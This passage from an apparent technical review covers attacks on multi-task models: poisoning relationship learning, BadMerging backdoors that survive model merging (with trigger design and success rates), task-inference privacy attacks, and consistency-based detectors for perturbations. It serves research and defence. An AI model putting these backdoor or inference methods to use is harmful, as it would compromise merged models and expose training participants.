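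The attacks also changed the learned relations. The tasks that received false data became strongly correlated with one another, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that defenders could use this as a clue. For fixed weights, the best Ω is proportional to the square root of the matrix WᵀW, so tasks whose weights point in similar directions count as related. False data that serves one purpose may well push the weights of several tasks in the same direction, which would plausibly explain the correlation. The clue is harder to use because tasks with clean data can also be strongly correlated, and people use the method to take advantage of such correlations.

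Sun, Cong and colleagues extended the study of data poisoning to federated multi-task learning in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning* (2020). In this setting, phones and other devices train together but each keeps its own data, so the developer can't inspect the data directly.

### Merging models that others have trained

In relationship learning, one developer trains all the tasks together. In model merging, several people each fine-tune a copy of the same pretrained model for a different task, and someone else adds up the copies' weights to make one multi-task model. Merging doesn't require the contributors' training data and takes much less computation than training on all the tasks, but the person merging has to trust models from strangers.

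The difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the pretrained weights is called a task vector:

Δθᵢ = θᵢ − θ_pre.

The merged model adds the task vectors to the pretrained weights, each scaled by a coefficient λᵢ between 0 and 1:

θ_merged = θ_pre + Σᵢ λᵢ Δθᵢ.

A common method, task arithmetic, sets every coefficient to 0.3. Others calculate a coefficient for each task or each layer.

Imagine a pretrained model with just three weights, (1.0, 2.0, 0.0). One contributor fine-tunes it to recognise traffic signs and gets (1.5, 2.0, 0.0), so the task vector is (0.5, 0, 0). Another fine-tunes it to recognise everyday objects and gets (1.0, 1.2, 2.0), so the task vector is (0, −0.8, 2.0). With coefficients of 0.3, the merged model is

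(1.0, 2.0, 0.0) + 0.3 · (0.5, 0, 0) + 0.3 · (0, −0.8, 2.0) = (1.15, 1.76, 0.6).

Suppose the second contributor is malicious and the third weight is his backdoor. When that weight exceeds 1, the model gives his chosen answer to any image with the trigger. The weight is 2.0 in the model he uploads, so the backdoor works there, but merging reduces it to 0.6, and the trigger then has no effect. A real backdoor is spread over many weights, but merging weakens it for the same reason.

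Merging shrinks the legitimate skills by the same factor, but they survive because the pretrained model already has them in part. In tests by Zhang, Chi and colleagues, the pretrained model scored 59% on average over six tasks, and merging raised this to 77%. The pretrained model has no learned response to an ordinary trigger, so 30% of the training may not be enough to make the trigger work.

For a while, merging backdoored models looked like a way to cancel out their backdoors. Arora and colleagues proposed this in 2024, as Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) recount in *Backdoor Vectors*.

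### A backdoor that survives merging

BadMerging overcomes the fading by using a trigger that already partly works on the pretrained model. In the example, this would be like starting the third weight at 1.2 instead of 0, so that any coefficient from 0 to 1 would leave it above the threshold. The attacker first searches for a small image patch that pushes the pretrained model towards his chosen class, then fine-tunes his own model to respond to the same patch. Zhang, Chi and colleagues observed that as the coefficient rises from 0 to 1, the features of a triggered image move gradually from their values at 0 to their values at 1. They therefore also trained the model on mixtures of these two sets of features, so that the backdoor would work at coefficients in between. The attacker doesn't need to know the coefficients, the merging method or the other tasks.

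All the models were versions of CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its features with those of the class names. Contributors fine-tune only the part that processes images, not the part that processes text, so the words "stop sign" have the same features in every contributor's model. This allows what Zhang, Chi and colleagues call an off-task attack. A contributor whose task has nothing to do with traffic can train a model to give images containing the trigger the features of a stop sign. If the merged model is later used to recognise traffic signs, it will mistake those images for stop signs. The attacker needs the name of the target class and a few pictures of it (five in the experiments), but no other data from the victim's task.

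The table shows the percentage of triggered images that the model assigned to the attacker's class. The attacker contributed a model for CIFAR100, a set of photographs in a hundred everyday classes, which was merged with five benign models using task arithmetic. The victim task in the last column is identifying car models.

| Attack | Attacker's model before merging | Merged model, attacker's task | Merged model, another contributor's task |
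|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 100 | 4.99 | 1.41 |
| Dynamic Backdoor (optimised patch) | 100 | 20.88 | 1.95 |
| BadMerging's trigger, clean model | 0.45 | 18.20 | 48.35 |
| BadMerging's training, ordinary trigger | 100 | 21.76 | 6.58 |
| BadMerging in full | 100 | 98.14 | 96.28 |

The full attack succeeded in 96.7% to almost 100% of cases on the attacker's own task and in 89% to almost 100% on the car task, across five merging methods and two choices of attacker's task. When the target was a stop sign, the model merged by task arithmetic classified 99.06% of the triggered traffic signs as stop signs. The patch covered 1.5% of the image, or 1% in attacks on the attacker's own task.

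Testing the merged model on ordinary images wouldn't reveal a backdoor. Average accuracy was 76.51% with only clean models, 76.39% with a backdoor in the attacker's task and 76.55% with one in the car task. The largest difference for any merging method was 0.19 percentage points, and some backdoored models were slightly more accurate than the clean ones.

Adding more tasks weakened the backdoor a little. As the number of merged models rose from two to eight, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 92.52% on the attacker's task and from 97.22% to 93.78% on the car task. Using a larger version of CLIP lowered the success rate by roughly 8 to 10 points, and Zhang, Chi and colleagues guess that the model's size makes it more robust.

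Their results also suggest that the attack is only partly a backdoor. They tested the trigger on a model merged from only the five benign contributions, and it still succeeded 96.44% of the time on CIFAR100 and 61.08% on the car task. In that test the attacker had contributed only the trigger patch, so the patch was acting as an adversarial example that works on many images. Adding a benign CIFAR100 model cut success on that task to 18.2%, because fine-tuning on the task largely repairs the weakness. The attacker's model seems to matter mainly because it replaces a benign one and reinforces the weakness instead of repairing it. Finding and removing the malicious model therefore does not necessarily make the merged model safe.

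### Why it helps the attacker if the tasks differ

Pawlak and colleagues represented the backdoor as a vector, the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. Adding more of this vector to a clean model strengthens the attack and hardly changes accuracy on ordinary images. Pawlak and colleagues also distinguish injected triggers, which are arbitrary patterns the model has to learn, from inherent triggers like BadMerging's, which exploit weaknesses the pretrained model already has.

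People also merge models that were fine-tuned for the same task in slightly different ways, since the merged model is often more accurate. Pawlak and colleagues merged one backdoored model with five clean ones, using coefficients of 0.2. The six models were either all for the same task or each for a different one. The table shows the success rates on the attacker's task, averaged over five target classes.

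| Trigger | Attacker's task | Same task merged | Different tasks merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected (BadNets) | CIFAR100 | 0.25% | 2.04% |
| Injected (BadNets) | ImageNet100 | 0.40% | 0.67% |
| Inherent (BadMerging) | CIFAR100 | 34.94% | 99.92% |
| Inherent (BadMerging) | ImageNet100 | 96.95% | 99.89% |

They attribute this to how little the vectors for different tasks overlap. A common measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Pawlak and colleagues measured between 0.54 and 0.56 for models of the same task, while Zhang, Chi and colleagues found an average of 0.042 between different tasks. Five clean CIFAR100 models all push the weights in a direction that repairs the weakness on CIFAR100, while five models for cars, scenery, satellite images, traffic signs and pets have little effect on it.

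Merging also works because of this low overlap, which lets the merged model retain its skill at each task when others are added. A backdoor can survive merging for the same reason.

The size of the effect is less certain. It is large on CIFAR100 but only three points on ImageNet100, where the backdoor survived almost intact among models of the same task. Zhang, Chi and colleagues had also reported success above 90% when merging models for one task. The two groups chose different target classes, and Zhang, Chi and colleagues designed their single-task trigger against a clean model for that task, while Pawlak and colleagues describe inherent triggers as designed against the pretrained model. Either difference could account for the 35%.

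Pawlak and colleagues also found that even injected triggers can survive merging. They combined several backdoor vectors into one, keeping only the weights that every vector changed in the same direction. With six merged models, this raised the BadNets trigger's success rate to 100% on both datasets, whether or not the tasks differed. When the tasks differed, average accuracy on ordinary images fell by a little over one point, so this attack is slightly easier to notice than BadMerging.

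### Defences for merged models

Zhang, Chi and colleagues tested four existing defences and concluded that none was effective. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for every class and flags a model if one class stands out with a score above 2. It flagged none of the four backdoored merged models, which scored between 0.89 and 1.78, while the two clean ones scored 0.89 and 1.48. MM-BD, a statistical test that flags p-values below 0.05, gave the backdoored models values from 0.34 to 0.71. Checking the contributed models before merging worked no better. A likely reason is that the pretrained model has natural weak spots for many classes, so the attacker's class doesn't stand out. They also tried fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network.

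Scale-Up, which examines individual images while the model is in use, did somewhat better than the paper's verdict suggests. It caught 39% to 73% of triggered images at a setting that also rejects about one ordinary image in ten. That is too unreliable to depend on, but it would make an attack riskier.

Later defences change the merged weights instead. Pawlak and colleagues trained a model with a simple backdoor of their own, triggered by a white square, and subtracted its vector from the merged model. This should also weaken an unknown backdoor if the two are similar enough. In tests with ten models for the same task, the subtraction cut BadMerging's success rate from 27% to 11% on CIFAR100 and from 84% to 51% on ImageNet100, and lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points. A milder subtraction had little effect on their own combined backdoor vectors, whose success rate fell from 97.21% to 94.69%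 and from 99.99% to 99.83%. They call the method a simple baseline and not a final solution.

The defence did much worse when the merged tasks differed. In *From Parameters to Feature Space*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared it with several other defences on six merged tasks. They also tested LoBAM, an attack through adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that contributors can train and share instead of a whole model. The attacker again contributed CIFAR100 and targeted the car task.

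| Defence | BadMerging: success | BadMerging: clean accuracy | LoBAM (adapters): success | LoBAM (adapters): clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.42% | 63.62% | 86.12% | 58.36% |
| Subtraction | 64.18% | 42.85% | 8.56% | 38.77% |
| SAU | 63.00% | 47.00% | 7.30% | 49.23% |
| SAM | 10.03% | 40.55% | 3.18% | 53.66% |
| PAM | 4.42% | 46.72% | 3.07% | 52.19% |
| LFPM | 0.49% | 58.67% | 3.84% | 54.45% |

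Subtraction lowered accuracy by about 20 points here. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of separating the weights that carry the backdoor from those that the legitimate tasks need. SAU is based on adversarial training, while SAM and PAM look for weights at which small changes hardly affect the loss.

LFPM, their own method, treats resistance to backdoors as one more task and merges it with the rest. The defender trains an additional model to give correct answers on 10,000 general photographs partly obscured by learned patterns. These patterns disturb the merged model's features much as a trigger would. The defender then moves the merged model's weights part of the way towards the additional model's weights. The defender doesn't need to know which contributor is malicious or what the trigger looks like.

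LFPM was clearly the best defence against BadMerging, but the adapter attack succeeded slightly less often against SAM and PAM than against LFPM, and LFPM was less than one point more accurate than SAM. LFPM also reduced accuracy unevenly across tasks. Accuracy fell by three points or less on four of the six tasks, but from 62.16% to 45.66% on satellite images and from 43.05% to 33.28% on traffic signs. A developer who needed the model for traffic signs would probably not accept that loss, although the undefended model was already a poor choice at 43%.

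Zhu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which makes the backdoor's features harder to separate from benign ones. It succeeded 99.96% of the time without a defence and 2.38% of the time with LFPM. This is encouraging, but a test by outsiders would carry more weight, because the designers of a defence are rarely the best people to break it.

Their experiments also show a side effect of the trigger. Although it targeted cars, it changed the merged model's predictions for 70% of the images in the other five tasks, on average, including 92% of the traffic signs. Much of this comes from the patch itself, which changed 56% of the predictions when each task had its own model. In another combination of tasks, however, merging raised the figure from 32% to 88%. LFPM reduced the 70% to 11.7%. (The paper's lower average of 9.85% includes the car task.)

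Attacks on merged language models are also developing. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes an attack on the merged model's safety training, and notes that earlier attacks used triggers, which defenders can look for.

### Related and unrelated tasks

Low similarity between tasks protects the target task in relationship learning but not in a merged model. In relationship learning, each task has its own weights and harm reaches the target through Ω, so a closely related task is the most dangerous and an unrelated one is harmless. In a merged model, all tasks use the same weights for processing images, so a backdoor from a model for everyday objects can affect a task as remote as traffic-sign recognition. The backdoor may even last longer because the honest models are so unrelated to it.

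Zhao and colleagues' attack makes the model perform worse on the target task's clean data, so a developer with a few trustworthy test examples for that task has a good chance of noticing it. BadMerging doesn't change performance on clean data, so to detect it the developer would have to test for triggers they have never seen.

Rezaei and Liu asked in 2019 whether poisoned images for an auxiliary task can plant a backdoor in the main task. Neither Zhao and colleagues' study nor BadMerging settles the question. The attacker in Zhao and colleagues' study only adds data, but the attack lowers accuracy in general instead of planting a backdoor, and the models have no backbone. The attacker in BadMerging plants a backdoor in another task, but controls the entire training of the model he contributes.

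## Finding out which tasks a model was trained on

Some attackers only want to learn how a model was trained, not change what it does. In *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can sometimes tell whether a given task was part of a model's training, which they call task inference. The attacker sees only the feature vectors that the backbone produces, not the heads or their outputs.

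A leak from the backbone matters because the backbone is often the only thing that participants in joint training share. Each participant can keep its own data and head, and the backbone is meant to hold only what the tasks have in common.

### What the presence of a task reveals

Membership inference finds out whether one record was in the training data, while property inference finds out a trait of the whole dataset, such as the proportion of women in a face dataset or whether any record has a certain trait. Task inference falls between the two in scope, and its harm depends on what the developer treats as a task.

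In a personalised photo-tagging app, each user may be a task. No single user has enough photos to train a network, so they train one backbone together and each gets a personal head. Task inference then reveals that a particular person took part, which could harm them if, say, all the participants were patients of a psychiatric clinic. If each user had contributed only one photo, the attack would be the same as membership inference.

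In a text model, each task may instead be a topic, with one head detecting posts about the programming language Python and other heads detecting other topics. Task inference then shows whether the developer trained the model on a given topic. This reveals little about any individual, but it could expose what a company is working on.

### The game and its two attackers

Abascal and colleagues define the attack as a game:

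1. A challenger trains a backbone on T tasks drawn at random from a larger population of tasks.
2. He flips a coin to decide whether to pick one of those T tasks or draw a new one from the same population.
3. He gives the attacker a batch of samples from the task he picked.
4. The attacker runs the samples through the backbone, examines the vectors and guesses how the coin fell.

If the task was part of training, a strong attacker receives some of the samples the backbone was trained on, while a weak attacker receives only other samples from the same task, such as different photos of the same person. The weak attacker is the more realistic threat to most people, because anyone can collect a few photos from social media, while the training photos may never have left the user's phone.

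Neither attacker trains shadow models, which are imitations of the target model. Many inference attacks use them to learn how a model responds to its training data, but building them requires a lot of similar data.

### Vectors that depend on one another

Earlier research had found that some image encoders produce very similar vectors for rotated or flipped copies of an image from their training data. Abascal and colleagues expected a similar effect for different samples of one task. They thought the samples' vectors would depend on one another more if the model had been trained on that task than if the task were new, and they based two attacks on this idea.

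The variance attack measures how much each coordinate varies across the k vectors e₁, …, eₖ and averages over the coordinates:

V = (1/d) · tr(Cov(e₁, …, eₖ)),

where d is the length of the vectors. The inner-product attack takes every pair of vectors and averages the absolute values of their products:

S = average of |eᵢ · eⱼ| over all pairs i ≠ j.

Each attack compares its result with a threshold. Three invented pairs of vectors show how the two measures differ.

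| Vectors | Variance | Absolute inner product |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (1.2, 1.8): close together | 0.02 | 4.8 |
| (1, 2) and (−1.2, −1.8): on opposite sides | 4.82 | 4.8 |
| (1, 2) and (2, −1): unrelated | 2.50 | 0 |

Dependence can raise or lower the variance, but it raises the absolute inner product in both cases. This may explain why the study found that the inner product ordered training tasks and new ones consistently, while their order by variance differed between the image and text models. An attacker who uses the variance therefore has to know whether training tasks have the higher or the lower variance, and has no labelled examples to learn this from.

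The inner-product attack often works better after whitening, which centres the vectors and rescales them so that no direction dominates. Abascal and colleagues estimated this rescaling from the vectors of all the other tasks in the experiment. The attacker doesn't need to know which of those tasks were part of training, but he does need samples from many of them. He also needs such samples to set a threshold based on percentiles. Someone who has only four photos of one person would therefore find the attack harder than it is in the game.

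### Why holding the training samples helps

To explain the difference between the two attackers, Abascal and colleagues replace the network with an average. Each task i has its own mean μᵢ, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around an overall mean μ̄ with variance σ̄² in each of d dimensions. The task's N samples are scattered around μᵢ with variance σ². The "backbone" is simply the average μ̂ of all the samples from all T tasks. The attacker averages his k samples to get μ_B and computes

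z = (μ̂ − μ̄) · (μ_B − μ̄).

Every training task pulls μ̂ slightly towards itself, so z tends to be positive for those tasks. For a new task it is zero on average. The expected values for a training task are

strong attacker: (d/T) · (σ̄² + σ²/N)

weak attacker: (d/T) · σ̄².

Both attackers benefit from the first term, which reflects how far the task lies from the overall mean. The strong attacker also benefits from σ²/N, which reflects the effect of the particular samples he holds.

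Whether this is enough depends on the noise. For a new task, z has a standard deviation of

√[ (d/T) · (σ̄² + σ²/N) · (σ̄² + σ²/k) ].

Abascal and colleagues ran a simulation with 256 tasks, 256 dimensions, eight samples per task and four for the attacker. If both variances are 1, the expected value is 1.125 for the strong attacker and 1 for the weak one, with a standard deviation of 1.19. If the variance within a task rises to σ² = 8, the expected values are 2 and 1 and the standard deviation is 2.45, so the strong attacker's signal is twice the weak one's.

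The formulas also show that training on more tasks would help protect the participants. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the signal relative to the noise for both attackers. More samples per task reduce the strong attacker's extra advantage but make the weak attack slightly easier, because μ̂ becomes a more precise average of the tasks.

### How often the attacks succeed

Abascal and colleagues trained a backbone on CelebA to recognise facial attributes, using 256 celebrities as the tasks, with 22 photos of each. They then tested the attacks on these people and on 256 others. For posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, the tasks were 128 users and the backbone was a small language model. For FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, the tasks were 128 writers, with 128 characters from each. Two further experiments used facial attributes and post topics as the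 tasks.

The table shows the results of the inner-product attack when the attacker flags the highest-scoring quarter of all tasks. Half of the tasks were used in training, so a perfect attack would flag 50% of the training tasks and none of the others. Guessing would flag 25% of each group.

| Tasks | Samples per attack (strong / weak) | Strong: training tasks flagged / others flagged | Weak: training tasks flagged / others flagged |
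|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA people | 8 / 4 | 46.7% / 3.3% | 27.4% / 22.5% |
| FEMNIST writers | 16 / 8 | 33.5% / 16.4% | 27.2% / 22.8% |
| Stack Overflow users | 8 / 4 | 50.0% / 0% | 34.1% / 15.8% |
| CelebA attributes | 16 / 8 | 42.6% / 7.4% | 29.0% / 21.0% |
| Stack Overflow topics | 32 / 16 | 48.3% / 1.7% | 47.6% / 2.4% |

When each task corresponds to one person, the strong attacker does far better than the weak one. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the variance attack identified 61.2% of the people in CelebA when given training photos and 2.9% when given fresh ones. The inner-product attack identified 98.5% of the Stack Overflow users when given training samples and 8.2% when given fresh ones. However, the strong attacker had twice as many samples in every experiment, which may explain part of the difference.

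The two attackers do almost equally well on Stack Overflow topics. The model has to learn what Python posts have in common to detect them, and fresh posts share those features. Fresh samples helped much less with facial attributes, so the two attackers aren't this close on every learning problem.

Although the weak attack on people succeeds at nearly three times its false-positive rate, almost all its accusations would be wrong if few of the people tested took part in training. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 took part. At a false-positive rate of 1%, he wrongly flags 99 people. With the CelebA rates, he correctly flags about three people if he has fresh photos and about 61 if he has the training photos. He could still easily test this many people, because each prediction takes about a tenth of a second on one graphics card.

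Abascal and colleagues presented the study at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. An unsigned online summary of that version, titled *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2026), lists another experiment, on a text-generating model personalised to Reddit users. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the strong attacker identified 19.7% of the training users and the weak attacker 19.0%. If these figures are right, fresh samples can be almost as useful to an attacker as training samples, even when each task is a person.

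### Overfitting and the number of tasks

Abascal and colleagues tested whether overfitting helps task inference as it helps membership inference. They trained eight models on different random sets of 128 Stack Overflow users and attacked them as training progressed. They also compared each model's loss on its training posts with its loss on posts by users outside the training set. For those users, they averaged the predictions of 16 randomly chosen heads. The strong attacker's success rose sharply even when the gap between the two losses was small.

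For the weak attacker, they measured how much better the model did on unseen posts by its own users than on posts by strangers. The attack's success also rose with this gap, though less regularly. The backbone had apparently learned something about each user as well as memorising individual posts. This is awkward for developers, because a personalised model is meant to do better for its own users. Reducing overfitting should help against the strong attacker but may leave much of the weak attacker's signal in place.

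On synthetic data, adding tasks or adding samples per task sharply reduced the strong attacker's success and narrowed the gap between the two attackers. Vector length made little difference. The results on real data fit the finding about samples, since the strong attack was weakest on the FEMNIST writers, who had far more samples each than the CelebA celebrities. But those two experiments also used different images and backbones.

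### Does sharing leak more than separate models?

Abascal and colleagues did not compare their backbones with single-task models. An earlier study they cite, *MTL-Leak* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2023; printed in a January 2024 journal issue), compared multi-task and single-task learning under two attacks. These were membership inference and model extraction, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model on its answers to queries. The attacker in the study can query the heads and train reference models. Across six multi-task architectures and two datasets, the study found multi-task learning more vulnerable to both attacks. The number of tasks and the complexity of the training data had an important influence on the results.

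A participant in the training may not need to query the finished model. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Protected Multi-Task Learning*, warned that someone could join the training through one task and obtain information about the model for another. They noted that earlier privacy methods for multi-task learning protected the records but not the models.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about sharing in *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*. They trained separate models for different tasks on the same data and let the attacker combine the outputs. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record not used in training, so guessing gives 0.5. On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, membership inference scored 0.767 against the age model, 0.657 against the gender model, 0.793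 against the race model and 0.925 against all three together. Huang and colleagues write that such a set of models leaks substantially more than one multi-task network, and that the multi-task network is notably less accurate on each task.

The two findings can both be true, because a multi-task model may leak more than a single-task model that does one of its tasks, but less than the set of single-task models needed to do them all. The second comparison is the relevant one for a developer who needs all the tasks, and it favours the shared network. However, if the shared network is less accurate, it may also fit its training data less closely, and that alone could reduce the leakage.

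Huang and colleagues also argue that unrelated tasks leak more in combination. For k models that leak equally, with a correlation ρ between their leaks, their formula for the amplification reduces to

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

This amplification is the reciprocal of the expression under the square root in the result derived from Mao and colleagues' proof. Unrelated tasks make it harder to fool all outputs at once but easier to recognise a training record by combining the outputs. With three models, the amplification is 3 if the leaks are unrelated and 1.5 if ρ = 0.5.

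In the test of this idea on CelebA, adding a nose-size classifier to a gender classifier raised the attack's AUC by 0.158, while adding a hat classifier, whose features were more similar to the gender classifier's, raised it by only 0.017. But in the main experiment, the attack's AUC was already 0.649 against the nose-size classifier alone, compared with 0.521 against the gender classifier alone, and this difference could account for most of the 0.158 increase.

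### Defences and what they cost

Abascal and colleagues clipped and normalised the gradients and used strong regularisation, mainly to keep the models from overfitting. These common precautions did not prevent task inference. The researchers suggest differential privacy as a defence but did not test it.

Training is differentially private with parameter ε if adding or removing one unit of data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Developers usually achieve this by limiting the influence of each unit and adding random noise. The unit is often a single record, which is too small to prevent task inference. With ε = 0.5, one photo can change a probability by a factor of at most 1.65, but for a person with 22 photos the limit rises to e¹¹, or about 60,000, which is too weak to be useful. The unit has to be all the data that one task contributes.

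The simple average from the Gaussian model gives a rough idea of how much noise is needed to protect a whole task. Removing one sample changes the average by at most 1/(NT) of the range the samples may span, and removing a whole task changes it by up to 1/T. Protecting a task therefore takes N times as much noise as protecting a single sample, or 22 times as much for the CelebA people. Collecting more photos of each person does not reduce the noise needed, but recruiting more people does. Protecting tasks may therefore be more practical for a model with millions of users than for one with 256.

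Topics are harder to protect. A developer may have only a few dozen, so each has a large influence on the backbone. A Stack Overflow post can also have several topics, so removing the Python task may leave many Python posts in other tasks' data. A guarantee for the Python task would also require the backbone to be much the same with or without training on that task, which limits how much it can adapt to Python.

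Some researchers have designed methods for protecting whole participants. In *Private Multi-Task Learning* (2023), Hu, Wu and Smith propose a relaxed form of differential privacy called billboard privacy. The information that everyone receives is differentially private, and each participant combines it with their own data to obtain a personal model. This relaxation is reasonable because a person's own model doesn't have to hide their data from them. In *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily give an algorithm that uses user-level differential privacy when learning the shared part of the model, which is the part that task inference targets. *Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning* sorts the formal definitions of private personalised learning into a taxonomy.

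Researchers do not yet know how much accuracy a backbone would have to lose before task inference failed. Huang and colleagues found that differential privacy weakened their combined membership attack with some loss of model performance, but the attack still did better than attacks on single models.

Sen and Borcea, in *FedMTL*, use encryption to hide the types of task from other parties while many devices train together, and report the same accuracy as without encryption. This protects the task types only during training, so anyone who can query the finished backbone can still try task inference on it.

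## Using the other tasks as a defence

A single-task classifier gives one answer per image, so a developer has no second answer to compare it with. The outputs of a multi-task model describe the same scene, so they should be consistent with one another. If a car's object detector finds nothing in a lane where the segmentation map shows another car, at least one of the two is wrong. An attack on one task may cause such a contradiction, and a simple program could check for it and warn the driving software.

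How well this defence works depends on whether an attacker can make the tasks' outputs wrong in the same way. That may be easier if the tasks share a backbone than if each has its own model. Researchers have tried both arrangements.

### Matching detected objects with segmented ones

Chen and colleagues used a separate model for each task. They compared object detection, which draws a labelled box around each object, with instance segmentation, which outlines each object's pixels and labels it too. An object counts as consistent if both models give it the same label and their boxes overlap enough, for example by 50% of the total area they cover. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the matched share of the detected objects and the matched share of the segmented ones. With m matches among N_det detected and N_seg segmented objects, it simplifies to

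C = 2m / (N_det + N_seg).

If the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation model finds eight, and six of them match, the score is 12/18, or 0.67. The check flags an image as attacked when its score is below a threshold, which Chen and colleagues let the developer choose. In one example, a threshold of 0.75 would flag ordinary images and one of 0.2 would miss attacked ones.

They paired six object detectors with five segmentation models and attacked each model in turn, using 1,000 driving images. They report the results as AUC, here the probability that an attacked image has a lower consistency score than an ordinary one. All 30 pairs scored above 0.85, most scored above 0.95, and the best reached 0.999.

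Chen and colleagues recommend pairing models with similar architectures and the same type of backbone, such as Faster R-CNN for detection and Mask R-CNN for segmentation, both with a ResNet-50 backbone. This is surprising because attacks transfer easily between such models. An attack on this detector cut its accuracy score from 30.2 to 0.18 out of 100, and the segmentation model's from 19.8 to 1.5. But the two models detected different numbers of nonexistent objects, with different labels and sizes, so few of them matched. Similar models' outputs also match more closely on ordinary images, which makes a drop in agreement easier to spot.

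The models in each of these pairs have the same backbone design but separate parameters, although the paper describes them as sharing a backbone. The experiments therefore don't show how well the check would work for two heads on one backbone.

The paper reports a detection rate of 99.9% for one of the best pairs but doesn't give the corresponding false-alarm rate. The AUC allows only a rough estimate of that rate. If the scores of attacked and ordinary images followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.999 would catch about 90% of attacked images with one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary ones. At 20 images per second, the speed Chen and colleagues measured, that is one false alarm every 50 seconds.

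The score would probably also miss the contradiction in the empty-lane example. Suppose a street contains 20 objects, both models find them all, and an attack removes one car from the detector's output. The score falls from 1 to 38/39, or 0.97. For one of the tested pairs, the average on unaltered images was only 0.91, so no sensible threshold would detect the missing car. The attacks in the main experiment caused errors all over the image, which are much easier to detect.

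In a small physical test that came closer to an attack on a single object, Chen and colleagues printed a stop sign with an adversarial pattern and drove towards it from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres, the object detector failed to recognise the sign but the segmentation model still recognised it, so the check logged an attack. A single disagreement affects the score more when few objects are in view. With two objects, losing one from the detector's output lowers the score to 0.67.

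### Comparing edges within one network

An earlier check, from *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022), works on a true multi-task model, with one ResNet-18 backbone and heads for segmentation and depth. These outputs contain no boxes to match, so the check compares edges. A car's outline, for example, usually appears as a change of colour in the photograph, a change of label in the segmentation map and a jump in the depth map.

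The check measures how similar the edges are between image and segmentation, image and depth, and segmentation and depth. Each comparison has its own threshold, and the check flags the image if at least two of the three scores fall below theirs. Klingner and colleagues also added a training loss that rewards matching edges, so that the edges match more closely on ordinary images.

They set the thresholds to give false alarms on 5% of ordinary images. The table shows the percentage of attacked images the check detected in two sets of driving images. All attacks used PGD, and the strength is the typical change per colour value, presumably on the scale from 0 to 255.

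| Images | Target of the attack | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Segmentation | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 |
| KITTI | Both tasks | 6 | 26 | 74 | 98 |
| KITTI | Both tasks and the check | 8 | 28 | 77 | 96 |
| Cityscapes | Segmentation | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes | Both tasks | 39 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes | Both tasks and the check | 38 | 83 | 99 | 100 |

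Flagging images at random would catch 5% of the attacks, so on KITTI the check is almost useless at strength 2 and misses most attacks at strength 4. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that PGD can already do a lot of harm at these strengths. They suggest that the network itself should withstand perturbations up to a strength of 4 to 8 and that the check should handle stronger ones.

The second task contributes less than one would expect from the design. In a test with FGSM on Cityscapes, the full check detected 75% of attacked images, averaged over six attack strengths. Comparing the image with only the depth map detected 73%, and with only the segmentation map, 67%. A network that does just one of these tasks could use the same defence, but a classifier could not, because a label has no edges to compare with those in the image.

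Random noise also sets off the check. At strength 8 on KITTI, the check flagged 96% of images with Gaussian noise, compared with 71% of those altered by a PGD attack on segmentation. Noise creates false edges in the image itself, so a grainy picture taken at night might cause an alarm even if both outputs are still usable.

Chen and colleagues argue that their method catches local perturbations better because Klingner and colleagues compare edges over the whole image. But Chen and colleagues average over all objects, which has much the same weakness. Klingner and colleagues suggest checking separate patches of the image, which might help, though more comparisons would also mean more chances of a false alarm.

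### An attacker who also fools the check

An adaptive attacker would try to make both outputs wrong but consistent with each other. Both groups tested such an attack with white-box access and concluded that their defence withstood it, but the tests are too limited to establish this.

Chen and colleagues first attacked both models together by maximising the sum of their losses. Their adaptive attack adds a term S, which measures how similar the two models' preliminary object proposals are:

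maximise β · S + (1 − β) · (L_det + L_seg).

A larger β puts more emphasis on agreement and less on causing errors.

| Attack | Detection accuracy | Segmentation accuracy | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detection alone | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation alone | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both, with consistent outputs | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

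The adaptive attack still ruined both outputs, and it raised the consistency score about halfway from its level under an attack on detection to its normal level. With β = 0.995, the AUC fell to 0.95, which Chen and colleagues consider high enough for the defence to be effective. For the same two bell curves as before, however, an AUC of 0.95 means that the check catches about 75% of attacked images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and only half at 1%. An attacker who knows the models and the threshold can also run the check and use only the images that pass.

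A better attack might be more effective, because this one makes the preliminary proposals similar, while the check compares the final boxes and labels. Chen and colleagues say the loss could be improved. The accuracy figures also match those of a detector with a transformer backbone paired with a ResNet-50 segmentation model, which is not a recommended combination. Similar models respond more alike to the same perturbation, so they may be easier to push into the same mistake. The paper gives no results for adaptive attacks on a recommended pair.

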